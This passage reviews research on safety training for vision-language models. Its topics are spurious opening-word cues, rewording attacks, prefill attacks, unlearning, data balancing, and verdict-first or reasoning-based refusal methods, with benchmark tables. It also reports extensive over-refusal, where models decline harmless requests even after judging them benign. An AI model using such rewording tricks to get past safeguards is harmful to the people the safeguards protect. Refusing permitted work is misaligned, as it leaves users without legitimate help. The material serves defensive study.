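Chen and colleagues counted the opening words of requests in VLGuard and SPA-VL to look for cues. In VLGuard, one common question word opened more than 80% of the requests with ordinary answers. Another word opened only harmful requests, all of which were paired with refusals. This pattern may come from how GPT-4V wrote the examples, since questions about harmless pictures are usually about what the pictures show, while harmful requests are more often instructions to produce something.

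The same question word is also the most common opening in SPA-VL, but there it precedes both refusals and answers. Starting harmless requests with this word raised the refusal rate of a model trained on SPA-VL with PPO from about 39% to 79%. Starting harmful requests with it made models trained on VLGuard less likely to refuse. The two tests used different requests, but the reversal suggests that the effect comes from the training data rather than the word itself.

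### The same requests in different words

The team measured the effect by rewriting VLGuard's harmful test requests to start with the word linked to answers, and its harmless ones to start with the word linked to refusals. They used one rewording of each harmless request and three of each harmful one, and counted a harmful request as answered if the model answered any of the three.

| Model | Harmful, original wording | Harmful, reworded | Harmless refused, original wording | Harmless refused, reworded | Accuracy on image questions |
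|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 64.3 | 90.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 64.1 |
| with mixed tuning | 0.2 | 55.0 | 4.5 | 91.8 | 64.3 |
| with post-hoc tuning | 0.2 | 46.8 | 2.7 | 90.8 | 64.0 |
| with NPO unlearning | 2.5 | 12.9 | 2.5 | 11.7 | 63.3 |
| with RMU unlearning | 1.3 | 10.2 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 62.9 |

*In percent. The two "harmful" columns give the attack success rate. Accuracy is the average of four benchmarks: VQAv2, TextVQA, ScienceQA and VizWiz.*

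The clearest evidence comes from the harmless requests. The original model refused 0.4% of them with either wording, so the jump to 91.8% must come from the safety tuning. Hiding the opening word from the mixed model made it more likely to refuse the reworded harmful requests and less likely to refuse the reworded harmless ones. Adding noise, blur or colour changes to the images made almost no difference, so the cue is in the text.

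Part of the rise from 0.2% to 55.0% on harmful requests comes from allowing three tries. With a single rewording, the mixed model answered 24.7% of the requests, and three independent chances at that rate would give about 57%. The original model also answered more requests when they were reworded. It answered 74.4% with a single rewording, so the mixed model still answered only a third as many. "Mirage" is too strong a word, although VLGuard's protection did fall from nearly complete to partial, which is a serious loss.

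The scoring may also exaggerate the number of harmful answers. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, judged every reply that wasn't a refusal, but only for relevance. Its instructions described a relevant reply as detailed, well organised and responsive to the question and the image, and did not mention harm. An on-topic warning would therefore count as a successful attack, and so would a harmless answer to a request that the rewording had softened. However, the share of outright refusals, which doesn't depend on the relevance judge, fell from 99.8% to 70.1% with a single rewording.

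Three rewordings also raised the mixed model's attack success rate on other benchmarks, from 0.6% to 48.8% on MM-SafetyBench and from 0% to 20% on FigStep. The smaller rise on FigStep makes sense because its images carry the harmful content, and rewording changes only the accompanying text.

The weakness also appears in models that have gone through their developers' full training, not only in those given small repairs. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) tested 16 such text models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They rewrote 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms and let each model respond ten times. For each model's most vulnerable form, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer was 15 to 71 percentage points higher than for the ordinary command.

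Klerings and colleagues then looked for the cause inside Gemma-2 2B. They found an internal feature that responds to commands and amplified it while the model read harmful requests in other grammatical forms. The model then refused every harmful request it had previously answered, whereas amplifying random features made it refuse only 18% of them on average. Amplifying the command feature also made the model refuse about half or more of the harmless requests it had answered, so the feature promotes refusal even without harm. Probes detected harm about equally well in every grammatical form, though with only about 70% accuracy. As in the experiments by Cao and colleagues, the models seemed to retain information about harm but not use it reliably.

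### Unlearning instead of labelled refusals

If labelled refusals create the cue, one option is to train without them. Like Chakraborty and colleagues' textual unlearning, the method in *Safety Mirage* pushes the model away from harmful material, but it uses VLGuard's images and has no refusal term. The overall loss is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{unlearn}} + \gamma\,(L_{\text{answer}} + L_{\text{stay}})$$

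L_answer is the usual loss for giving good answers to harmless requests, and L_stay keeps the model close to its original behaviour on harmless data. Together they make up the retain loss, and γ sets its weight. Chen and colleagues found that applying unlearning methods designed for text models directly to vision-language models often made training unstable or ruined the model, so they included L_answer to prevent this.

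They tried two versions of the unlearning term. The first, negative preference optimisation (NPO), keeps only the part of DPO that makes a bad example less likely:

$$L_{\text{unlearn}}^{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\tau}\log\sigma\!\left(-\tau\log\frac{P_\theta(x_{\text{harm}})}{P_0(x_{\text{harm}})}\right)$$

The symbols mean the same as in the DPO loss, and τ is 0.6. In this implementation, x_harm is the harmful request without a reply. The loss falls as the trained model gives the example a lower probability than the original model did. It levels off at zero, unlike Chakraborty and colleagues' unlearning term. For NPO, L_stay has the same form but without the minus sign before τ inside σ. It uses harmless examples, so minimizing it keeps their probability high. The weight γ is 1.0.

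The second version, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), acts on activations instead of probabilities:

$$L_{\text{unlearn}}^{\text{RMU}} = \big\|M_\theta(x_{\text{harm}}, y_{\text{harm}}) - c\,v\big\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{stay}}^{\text{RMU}} = \big\|M_\theta(x_{\text{safe}}) - M_0(x_{\text{safe}})\big\|^2$$

M_θ stands for the activations in layers 4 to 6 of the model being trained, and M₀ for those of the original. The vector v is random, and c, set to 10, controls its length. The first loss pushes the activations for a harmful request and its harmful reply towards v. The second keeps the activations for harmless examples close to those of the original model. Both losses are averages over examples, and γ is 1.2. The original LLaVA models generated the harmful replies, and Llama-2-13B-Chat selected the worst ones.

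Both versions held up much better under rewording. After three rewordings, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with NPO and 10.2% with RMU, compared with 55.0% after mixed tuning. Average accuracy on image questions fell by 0.7 points with NPO and 1.2 with RMU. But with the original wording, ordinary tuning stopped slightly more attacks on both VLGuard and SPA-VL.

Unlearning had a larger advantage on harmless requests from SPA-VL. Even without rewording, the mixed model refused 68.7% of them, compared with 14.7% for the original model and 16.6% and 18.1% for the unlearned models.

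The method also works with little data. Using a random tenth of the safety examples, RMU reduced the attack success rate on VLGuard to 7.5% (22.1% after rewording) without lowering average accuracy on the four benchmarks.

*SafeEraser* (2025) reports less favourable results for unlearning. On its benchmark of 3,000 images and 28,800 question-answer pairs, existing methods could not easily remove harmful content without reducing performance, and they often made models forget too much. Adding a loss term cut LLaVA models' refusal rate on safe questions by 79.5%. So unlearning can cause over-refusal too, and the good results in *Safety Mirage* may depend heavily on its retain loss.

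### Irrelevant answers in place of refusals

A low attack success rate could mean that the unlearned models refuse harmful requests, or only that they fail to answer them. Chen and colleagues report the two outcomes separately:

| Model | On-topic answer | Irrelevant | Refusal | On-topic answer, reworded | Irrelevant, reworded | Refusal, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 64.3 | 30.1 | 5.7 | 74.4 | 22.0 | 3.6 |
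| with mixed tuning | 0.2 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 24.7 | 5.2 | 70.1 |
| with NPO unlearning | 2.5 | 46.4 | 51.1 | 7.0 | 48.7 | 44.3 |
| with RMU unlearning | 1.3 | 94.0 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 89.3 | 5.7 |

*Responses to VLGuard's harmful requests, in percent, with a single rewording in the last three columns.*

After RMU, 94.0% of the responses were irrelevant and 4.8% were refusals, slightly fewer than before training. The judge's instructions define irrelevant responses as vague, poorly written or nonsensical. This result follows from RMU's training objective, which turns the activations for harmful content into something close to noise. A model that continues from noise will probably produce text unrelated to the request.

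With NPO, by contrast, refusals rose from 5.7% to 51.1%, although the training data, as described, contains no refusals. This fits the view that image training suppresses refusals without erasing them. Making harmful requests less probable may have been enough to bring some of the old refusals back, but the paper doesn't test this explanation.

RMU blocks harmful answers but doesn't restore refusals. That may be enough for someone concerned only with misuse. An irrelevant reply may even help an attacker less than a refusal, because a refusal makes it clear that rewording is worth trying. But users can also tell from a refusal that the model recognized the request and declined it, often with a reason, so someone with a legitimate purpose can explain it. After an irrelevant reply, the same person may think the model misread the picture or is broken. A person who asks about self-harm gets no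 suggestion of where to find help. A vague reply to a question about a dangerous chemical could be even worse if the user takes it for an answer.

Irrelevant replies also make it harder to measure the loss of helpfulness. The paper's over-refusal figures count only explicit refusals, and the paper reports irrelevant replies only for harmful requests. If RMU also gave nonsense replies to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the 7.6% in the first table would not include them. The small drop in accuracy on image questions suggests that ordinary requests are mostly unaffected, but those benchmarks contain few borderline cases. An evaluation of unlearning should therefore measure how often the model answers harmless requests usefully, not just how often it refuses them.

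*EviSafe* (2026) makes a similar criticism of safety tests in general, warning that scoring only the outcome mixes up responses based on real evidence of harm with accidental refusals and general caution. Its own test also records which evidence of harm a model identifies and whether the model's response changes when that evidence is removed. The results suggest that one model, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision, often found the evidence but didn't act on it. By this standard, an irrelevant reply is weak evidence of safety because it gives no sign that the model detected the harm.

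Many requests have a better response than a refusal or an irrelevant reply. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) pairs harmless instructions with harmful images and tests for safe completion, in which the model helps without adding to the danger. It found that models tend either to refuse outright or to produce dangerous content. Neither RMU nor VLGuard's harmful images train models in safe completion.

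### Balancing the data instead

The results in *Safety Mirage* also suggest a simpler repair. If the cue comes from unbalanced wording, a developer could rewrite the examples so that each opening word appears equally often with refusals and answers. The word would then no longer predict the label, and the model could still learn to refuse in plain language. The paper's comparison doesn't include a rebalanced VLGuard, but several studies from 2026 test parts of the idea.

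Klerings and colleagues tested this view on text. They found that 59% to 87% of the prompts in the training data of three open model families were commands. They then instruction-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model with safety examples written either all as commands or in many grammatical forms. Varying the forms cut the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer in ten tries from 85% to 8% for the most vulnerable form, and from 41% to about 12% on average across all eight forms. General capability hardly changed.

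However, success on ordinary commands rose from 0% to 23%, making them the new weak point. Klerings and colleagues suggest this happened because the model saw fewer harmful commands, while the rest of its training data still consisted mostly of commands it should follow. So balancing only the safety examples isn't enough if the much larger body of ordinary data has the same bias. They conclude that no dataset can be perfectly balanced, and regard their experiment more as evidence about the cause than as a complete fix.

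A developer can also add harmless examples that share wording with the harmful ones. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each harmful training request while keeping the rest of the wording. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about retrieving documents legally. They compared adding 248 of these examples to a set of refusals with adding about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca to the same set.

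With the Alpaca data, a version of Llama 3 refused an average of 90% of harmless requests across five tests, including 96% of school maths problems. With the 248 matched examples, those rates were 29% and 1%. Safety was slightly worse, with an average attack success rate of 4.4% instead of 0.5%. Harmless examples that were less similar to the harmful requests worked less well, which suggests that the close match in wording mattered more than the amount of data. The experiment used text and identified refusals by matching phrases, but the method costs very little.

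Yousaf and colleagues argue that such borderline examples are much harder to build for multimodal models, because safety can depend on subtle details of both the image and the text. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built them by editing images for *ContraSafe-VL*. Their dataset has 10,115 pairs with identical text, where one image makes the request harmful and the other makes it harmless, so the wording can't predict the label within these pairs. The team edited some images from harmful to harmless and others from harmless to harmful, so that traces of editing wouldn't become a new cue.

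The training combines DPO with a loss that compares images instead of replies:

$$L_{\text{image}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\tau\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(y\mid m,q)}{P_0(y\mid m,q)} - \log\frac{P_\theta(y\mid m',q)}{P_0(y\mid m',q)}\right]\right)$$

Here q is the shared text, y is a good reply for image m, and m′ is the other image in the pair. The loss falls as y becomes more likely with m than with m′. If y is a refusal, the model has to use the harmful image to make y more likely, because the text is the same for both images.

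The average safety score over eight benchmarks rose from 71.5 to 96.9 for Qwen2-VL-7B, from 80.8 to 96.9 for InternVL3.5-8B, and from 92.0 to 96.4 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Average capability fell by about one point for Qwen2-VL and half a point for Qwen3-VL, and rose slightly for InternVL3.5. The tuned Qwen2-VL refused 6.3% of harmless requests with sensitive images. Without the pairs and the image loss, its balance between safety and over-refusal was worse, so the contrast itself seems to help.

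These results are promising, but Wu and colleagues don't test reworded requests. Only 38% of the dataset's 53,101 examples belong to pairs, and the others could still contain wording cues. Two of the models that helped label the data also scored the results, one for safety and the other for over-refusal, which may favour the method. The repair is also fairly large, with a first round of training on 20,000 examples followed by preference training on the full set.

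Balancing the requests may not be enough if the replies all share a stock refusal. In text experiments, *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on either refusal sentences alone or reasons for declining alone. The model trained on refusal sentences answered 48% of XSTest's safe prompts after 256 safety examples and only 24% after 1,024. The model trained on reasons answered 71% with either number of examples, and both versions answered no more than 3% of AdvBench's harmful prompts. A fixed sentence may be easier for a model to attach to a surface cue than an explanation that has to fit the request. *SafeCoT* (2025) found that a vision-language model trained to refuse without reasoning rejected every request in an unfamiliar test, including the harmless ones.

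The presence of an image can also be a cue, separate from the wording of the request. Zhang and colleagues found that attaching a blank image changed refusals even when the image came after the request, where it couldn't alter how the model had processed the words. Blocking later parts of the input from using the image removed some or all of the effect in most of the models tested. Rewriting requests wouldn't remove this cue, so a balanced dataset would also need harmful and harmless requests both with and without images.

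## The view that models should judge a request before answering it

Ordinary safety fine-tuning trains a model on examples of refusals and answers without requiring it to decide whether a request is harmful. The model can pick up on any difference between the two kinds of example, including an opening word or the presence of an image. Several teams instead have the model judge the request first and then write a reply that fits the judgement.

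Proponents argue that judging first also eases the conflict between safety and helpfulness. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model starts either refusing or answering from the first words of its reply, so training that makes refusals more likely can also make it turn down harmless requests. If the model gives a verdict first, it can learn to refuse every time it judges a request harmful and answer fully when it judges one harmless. The verdict can be a single token or several paragraphs of reasoning, and some methods keep checking while the model writes.

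### A one-token verdict

CASA (Classification Augmented with Safety Attention), which Kumar and colleagues developed for Qwen2.5-Omni, uses the shortest verdict. They observed that harmful and harmless questions already form separate clusters in the 3B model's last layer, although the model answers many of the harmful ones. Cao and colleagues found something similar when they probed text models. Kumar and colleagues reasoned that a model forced to state a verdict might start using this separation.

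CASA puts a "safe" or "unsafe" token at the front of every training reply. If x is the request, c the verdict and y the reply, the model now learns

$$P(c, y \mid x) = P(c \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, c)$$

With u for the unsafe token and s for the safe one, the loss for ordinary safety fine-tuning becomes

$$L(\theta) = \beta\big[-\log P_\theta(u \mid x_{\text{harm}}) - \log P_\theta(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x_{\text{harm}}, u)\big] + (1-\beta)\big[-\log P_\theta(s \mid x_{\text{safe}}) - \log P_\theta(y_{\text{resp}} \mid x_{\text{safe}}, s)\big]$$

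The second term in each bracket is easy to learn because the verdict already settles what kind of reply should follow. This moves the competition between safety and utility to the verdict, although Kumar and colleagues say it removes the competition. For a borderline request, the terms for u and s still pull in opposite directions, and β still affects which one dominates.

A second component helps the model find harmful content buried in a long prompt. The researchers ran a fixed sentence through the original model, stating that the question, audio or image contains a malicious query, and saved its hidden states, E. A small attention module compares these with the hidden states of the actual prompt, h:

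$$K = \mathrm{sg}(h)W_k, \quad Q = E\,W_q, \quad V = \mathrm{sg}(h)W_v, \quad v = \mathrm{Aggregate}\big(\mathrm{Attention}(K, Q, V)\big)$$

The matrices W are learned, and sg means that training the module doesn't change the prompt's hidden states. During training, v approached 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. It scales the two logits, the raw scores from which the model calculates the probability of each token:

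$$\ell_u' = v\,\ell_u, \qquad \ell_s' = (1-v)\,\ell_s$$

When the trained model is in use, CASA blocks all other tokens at this position and replaces the two logits with v and 1 − v. If the model picks the token with the higher score, the verdict is "unsafe" whenever v is above one half. The module works much like a small classifier inside the model, although Kumar and colleagues stress that CASA needs no external classifier or extra prediction head. A developer could presumably move the cut-off to make the model stricter or more lenient without retraining, though the paper doesn't try this.

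The harmful training questions are all text and come from HarmBench, SafetyBench, JailbreakBench and AdvBench. The harmless ones come from Alpaca. The researchers paired each harmful question with a refusal picked at random from a separate list. They trained with LoRA on four A100 processors, adjusting about 58 million weights in the 7B model.

### CASA's results on text, images and speech

Kumar and colleagues compared CASA with ordinary safety fine-tuning and with circuit breaking, an earlier method that alters a model's internal representations to block harmful output. They also tested each model with a written instruction to evaluate the question and to answer only if it is safe.

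| Model and method | Text jailbreaks | JailBreakV-28K sample | MM-SafetyBench images | Spelled-out speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, no added safety training | 42.3 | 36.8 | 37.9 | 81.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.4 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 71.0 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.9 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| CASA | 0.0 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 2.3 |
| CASA with written instruction | 0.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| 7B, no added safety training | 33.5 | 37.9 | 38.1 | 64.2 |
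| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.0 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 25.0 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.3 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 24.4 |
| CASA | 0.0 | 0.7 | 9.0 | 1.1 |
| CASA with written instruction | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

*Attack success rate in percent, judged by Claude 3.7. In the last column, a voice spells out the harmful word and written text asks the rest.*

The paper's main claim is that CASA lowers the attack success rate by an average of more than 97% in relative terms. This holds only with the written instruction. Without that instruction, the average reduction across these four tests is about 90% for the 3B model and 93% for the 7B.

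On MM-SafetyBench images, CASA alone did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. The 3B model's average rate was 7.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and 9.2% with CASA. The paper's main table makes CASA look better because it lists 14.9% for ordinary fine-tuning, but the detailed results show that this is the rate for the hardest of three image types. Ordinary fine-tuning was also enough for plainly spoken requests. It cut the 3B model's rate from 16.5% to 0.6%, while CASA cut it to zero. Neither method used images or audio in training.

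CASA did far better when an attack hid the harmful word or tried to bypass the start of a refusal. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as a phrase of agreement. Across four prefill lengths, this worked on 16% to 67% of requests after ordinary fine-tuning and 2% to 51% after circuit breaking, but never against CASA. CASA's verdict doesn't depend on the opening words of the reply, so replacing them doesn't change it. The paper doesn't test an attacker who also sets the verdict, which anyone running an open model could do.

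Removing the attention module but keeping the verdict token gave the most important result for the general argument. The 3B model then answered 26.8% of image requests and 61.9% of spelled-out ones, which was worse than ordinary fine-tuning on images and only slightly better on spelling. Asking for a verdict first was therefore not enough, and most of CASA's advantage came from the module that made the verdict more accurate.

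### Small tests and an unmeasured cost

The test sets are small. Kumar and colleagues used 176 harmful questions for the speech and prefill tests, 280 requests from JailBreakV-28K and 400 from MM-SafetyBench. On 176 questions, a rate of 2.3% means four answers, and a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7%. The text jailbreaks used only two templates.

The paper also reports no check for overlap between training and test questions. The named sources differ, but their topics are similar, and public collections of harmful questions often share material. Any overlap would make the success rates misleadingly low. It would affect the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, which presumably used the same training data, less than the comparison with circuit breaking, which used its own.

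The evidence on helpfulness is encouraging but incomplete. Thirteen trained linguists compared CASA's replies to harmless text questions with the original model's. They preferred CASA's reply for clarity in 64.3% of comparisons and the original's in 17.7%. For usefulness, the figures were 51.7% and 27.6%. The linguists and Claude, which also judged the replies, disagreed on accuracy, an important measure. The linguists rated CASA's reply as equal or better 84.6% of the time, while Claude did so only 57% of the time.

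On MME, the 3B model's perception score rose from 1,097 to 1,621. Training on text is very unlikely to have improved its vision this much. The model may have learned to answer multiple-choice questions more directly, since many of the original model's replies began with fillers such as "Well". None of these tests includes harmless requests that look dangerous, like those in XSTest or MOSSBench, so CASA's effect on over-refusal is unknown. Kumar and colleagues limit their claims to openly malicious requests and don't test harm that depends on sound and images together, which Omni-SafetyBench is designed to test.

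### Judging through written reasoning

A single token is too short to explain why a request is dangerous, and some requests are dangerous only because of how their parts fit together. Ding and colleagues built the Multi-Image Safety dataset (MIS) for such cases. Each example has two images and a request that connects them. For instance, a picture of a camera and a picture of a bedroom are both harmless, but a request that combines them may be for help with secret filming.

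Language models wrote the requests and an image generator made most of the pictures, which human experts and GPT-4o then filtered. Requests with dangerous wording went into the training set of 4,000 examples, while those with neutral wording went into a test set of 2,185. Another 100 test examples use existing images. A model trained on MIS therefore can't pass the test just by recognising dangerous text. InternVL2.5-78B wrote the training replies, which describe the images, reason about the intent and then respond safely.

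After training on these examples and 500 general ones, InternVL2.5-8B scored 0.83 points higher on average across five general benchmarks. General examples made up 11% of the data, a smaller share than in the team's VLGuard runs, which again suggests that the wording of the replies matters.

Writing out its reasoning doesn't by itself make a model safe. Lou, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 11 multimodal reasoning models in *Think in Safety* and found that training for reasoning raised attack success by about 11.5 points on average. Some models noticed the harm but then justified it, for example by treating the request as educational. But longer reasoning could also help. On SIUO, where harmless images and harmless text combine into something unsafe, Kimi-VL's safety score rose from 25.0 to 35.9 in its reasoning version.

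To teach models to use their reasoning for safety, Lou and colleagues made a dataset of 4,394 examples, 977 of them safe. The images and requests come from VLGuard and SPA-VL. DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model, received a caption of each image, the request, the original reply and written safety rules, and wrote out reasoning that led to the reply. Under the rules, a model should answer some requests, refuse others and answer the rest with care. Another language model and human annotators then checked the results. Training used LoRA on a single A100 processor.

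| Model and training data | FigStep ASR | MM-SafetyBench ASR | SIUO safety score | MSSBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision, no safety training | 72.2 | 79.6 | 17.3 | 48.9 |
| VLGuard | 36.6 | 27.2 | 45.5 | 63.9 |
| MIS | 68.0 | 46.0 | 41.9 | 65.6 |
| Think-in-Safety, replies only | 20.8 | 16.4 | 63.5 | 63.9 |
| Think-in-Safety, with reasoning | 15.8 | 21.8 | 71.3 | 66.3 |
| LLaVA-CoT, no safety training | 84.8 | 72.3 | 27.0 | 51.7 |
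| VLGuard | 62.6 | 14.8 | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| MIS | 59.6 | 45.5 | 52.1 | 54.9 |
| Think-in-Safety, replies only | 28.6 | 6.7 | 67.7 | 54.0 |
| Think-in-Safety, with reasoning | 12.2 | 8.9 | 74.9 | 59.2 |

*In percent. Lower is better in the first two columns and higher in the last two. MSSBench pairs the same request with a safe and a dangerous situation, and its score averages the two.*

Most of the improvement remained when Lou and colleagues trained on the replies without the reasoning. Including the reasoning helped further on FigStep, SIUO and MSSBench, but raised the attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench for both models. The researchers said longer reasoning sometimes led the model to classify a harmful request as neutral. Training on MIS worked well on MSSBench but left R1-Onevision answering 68.0% of FigStep's requests, so practice in connecting two images didn't help much with reading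 harmful text in a single image.

The researchers also scored the reasoning and the final answer separately. After training with reasoning, R1-Onevision gave unsafe answers to 15.8% of FigStep requests, and in nearly all of those cases the reasoning contained nothing unsafe. Safe reasoning can therefore still be followed by an unsafe answer. The reasoning may not have addressed the danger at all, so its safety doesn't show that the model judged the request correctly.

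### Judging in the model's own words

Yousaf and colleagues found that Think-in-Safety also makes models refuse far too often. In one of their examples, the model was given a picture of a basketball game and had to say whether the sentence "Shoot!!" was safe. It wrote in its reasoning that the picture suggested the harmless, sporting meaning, but it refused anyway because the safety rules it had learned required avoiding ambiguity.

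Yousaf and colleagues suspect that the outside teacher is part of the problem, because a model that copies DeepSeek-R1's reasoning also copies its threshold for refusing and drifts away from its own way of responding. Their alternative, Self-Guided Safety Alignment (SGSA), produced the self-written training examples mentioned earlier.

It is difficult to get safe training examples from an unsafe model. When LLaVA-CoT was told that a prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, its attack success rate fell from 55.6% to zero for typed requests, but only from 70.1% to 51.5% when the harmful text was in an image. SGSA therefore calls the model three times for each harmful request. First, the model is given a short safety warning and reasons about the request. It then rewrites that reasoning to explain why the request is harmful and should be declined. In the third call, it uses the new reasoning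 to write a refusal that refers to the image and suggests a safe alternative. For harmless requests, the model's normal replies go into the training set unchanged.

The resulting 4,055 examples use the same requests as a cleaned version of Think-in-Safety, so the comparison mainly tests who wrote the replies.

| Model and training | Average ASR | MMSafeAware, harmless rejected | MOSSBench, harmless refused | Average capability |
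|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | 58.1 | 45.1 | 16.3 | 61.5 |
| with Think-in-Safety | 2.8 | 82.0 | 61.3 | 61.1 |
| with SGSA | 1.7 | 57.5 | 54.3 | 62.2 |
| R1-Onevision | 60.3 | 63.5 | 3.3 | 63.1 |
| with Think-in-Safety | 1.3 | 82.9 | 56.0 | 58.2 |
| with SGSA | 2.6 | 69.2 | 48.3 | 62.6 |

*In percent. The ASR averages FigStep and a small version of JailBreakV-28K.*

SGSA kept nearly all of the safety gain for both models. Its advantage on harmless requests is much larger on MMSafeAware, where the model only has to say whether a request is safe, than on MOSSBench, where it has to help. Gains in judgement therefore seem to carry over only partly to helping. The trained models also still refuse many more harmless requests than the original models did. R1-Onevision refused 3.3% of MOSSBench's harmless requests before training and 48.3% afterwards.

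The experiments also show why the reasoning and the final decision need separate guidance. When LLaVA-CoT was trained on its own unguided replies, the average attack success rate was 51.4%. Adding the warning lowered it to 40.5%, adding guided reasoning lowered it to 29.9%, and guiding the final reply too lowered it to 1.7%. Merging the guidance into one call left the attack success rate on FigStep at 61.5%.

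SGSA also has weaknesses. After SGSA, LLaVA-CoT refused 71.8% of the harmless MOSSBench requests whose images discourage something harmful, such as with a prohibition sign, compared with 62.0% after Think-in-Safety. On BeaverTails-V, a safety test, its rate of harmful replies fell from 61.8% to 30.0%, a much smaller improvement than on FigStep. The guiding prompts may also need rewriting for each new model, which would add some work.

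### Checking while the model writes

A model can also judge its reply as it writes. Tang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Reminder*, noticed that some models begin a harmful answer but end it with a warning that the activity is dangerous or illegal. They call this delayed safety awareness and try to make the warning come earlier.

Their revised paper from 2026, *SafetyReminder* by Tang, Xin and colleagues, trains a soft prompt, a short sequence of learned vectors that takes the place of written words. It has only four vectors, and the model's own weights stay fixed. If S is the soft prompt and p the beginning of a harmful answer, the training loss is

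$$L(S) = -\log P(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x_{\text{harm}}, p, S) - \log P(y_{>k} \mid x_{\text{safe}}, y_{\leq k}, S) + 0.05\,L_{\text{cls}}$$

The first term teaches the model to stop and refuse partway through a harmful answer. The second teaches it to continue normally after the first k tokens of a harmless answer. The last term uses a small classifier, trained on 512 text prompts, to separate the activations for harmful and harmless requests. The soft prompt needed only 512 image-text examples.

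After every 16 tokens, the system temporarily adds the soft prompt to the text and runs the classifier. If the harm score is above 0.8, the soft prompt stays and steers the model towards a refusal. Otherwise, the system removes it and the answer continues.

The method reduced the average attack success rate across three benchmarks and three adversarial attacks from 76.1% to 5.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 50.0% to 4.7% for Qwen2-VL-7B. For computed attack images of the kind that got past VLGuard, it reduced the success rate against Qwen2-VL from 97.4% to 8.0%. On MM-Vet, a test of general image understanding, Qwen2-VL's score hardly changed and its refusal rate rose only from 3.7% to 4.1%.

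The earlier version reduced performance more, lowering Qwen2-VL's MM-Vet score from 59.0 to 55.8. Its detector's precision and recall imply at least one false alarm on about 10% of harmless prompts for Qwen2-VL and 14% for LLaVA. A false alarm doesn't always cause a refusal, because the soft prompt is also trained to let harmless answers continue. If detection comes late, the user may already have seen the start of a harmful answer.

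*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeThink, which corrects a model's reasoning before the final answer and needs no training. A separate safety model, Llama-Guard-3, scores each reasoning step. If the score falls below a threshold, SafeThink rejects the step, inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely" and has the model try again.

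On HADES, SafeThink cut R1-Onevision's attack success rate from 69.1% to 5.7%. The base model, Qwen2.5-VL, had a rate of 19.1%, so SafeThink more than reversed the increase that came with reasoning training. Correcting only the first one to three steps was usually enough. Two samples with the phrase could be enough to produce a safe step, while sampling up to 20 alternatives without it produced none. Reasoning training, like image training, may therefore leave the ability to refuse intact.

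The researchers chose the phrase using 500 samples from the same four benchmarks they used for testing. A three-word phrase can hold little information about those samples, so this probably made little difference. The tests of helpfulness have a larger weakness. Average accuracy on MathVista, a set of maths problems with images, stayed at about 63.5%, but few maths problems would set off a safety monitor. A stricter threshold lowered R1-Onevision's accuracy from 65.0% to 61.4%, so unnecessary corrections can make answers worse.

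### The cost of each answer

| Method | Training examples | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| CASA | about 16,000, text only | one verdict token and one attention pass over the prompt |
| MIS | 4,500 | a longer reply when the model explains a danger |
| Think-in-Safety | 4,394 | none beyond the reasoning the model already writes |
| SGSA | 4,055 | none beyond the reasoning the model already writes |
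| SafetyReminder | 512, plus 512 for the classifier | about 9% to 11% fewer tokens per second |
| SafeThink | none | 0.1 to 0.6 seconds, plus running a separate safety model |

The SafetyReminder figure comes from the 2025 version. The 2026 version adds the soft prompt at every check, so its speed may differ. SafeThink's delay was 1% to 7% of the original response time, but Ghosal and colleagues measured it on jailbreak prompts. Refusals are often short, so the figure may not apply to ordinary use, where the monitor has to read every reasoning step of a full answer. The separate safety model also takes up memory, which the timings don't measure.

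Think-in-Safety and SGSA appear to add no computation only because reasoning models already generate reasoning before they answer. Training a model that normally answers at once to do the same would add a passage of reasoning to every reply, even to harmless requests. For such a model, CASA's single token would probably require much less computation, at least when prompts are short.

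## Is training on text alone enough?

CASA and textual unlearning both take their training questions from text. If text is enough, a developer doesn't need to collect harmful images. Two papers from 2024 tested this on LLaVA-v1.5-7B and got nearly opposite results. Zong and colleagues found that most image attacks still worked after text-only safety training. In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that on several common benchmarks, text-only training worked almost as well as training with images, but they argued that those benchmarks mainly test text.

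### Opposite results on the same model

Zong and colleagues compared VLGuard with an earlier text-only safety dataset, adding the same 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples to each.

| Safety data | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, pressed to agree | Harmless image, harmful request | Harmful image | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 78.3 | 87.5 | 72.6 | 90.4 |
| Text only | 0.0 | 8.9 | 85.1 | 56.6 | 87.0 |
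| VLGuard | 0.0 | 13.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

*Percentage of requests answered, by phrase matching.*

Text training stopped the model from answering any plain harmful request, and it did slightly better than VLGuard when a prompt pressed the model to agree. But it barely changed the result on FigStep, and the model still answered more than half of the requests about harmful images.

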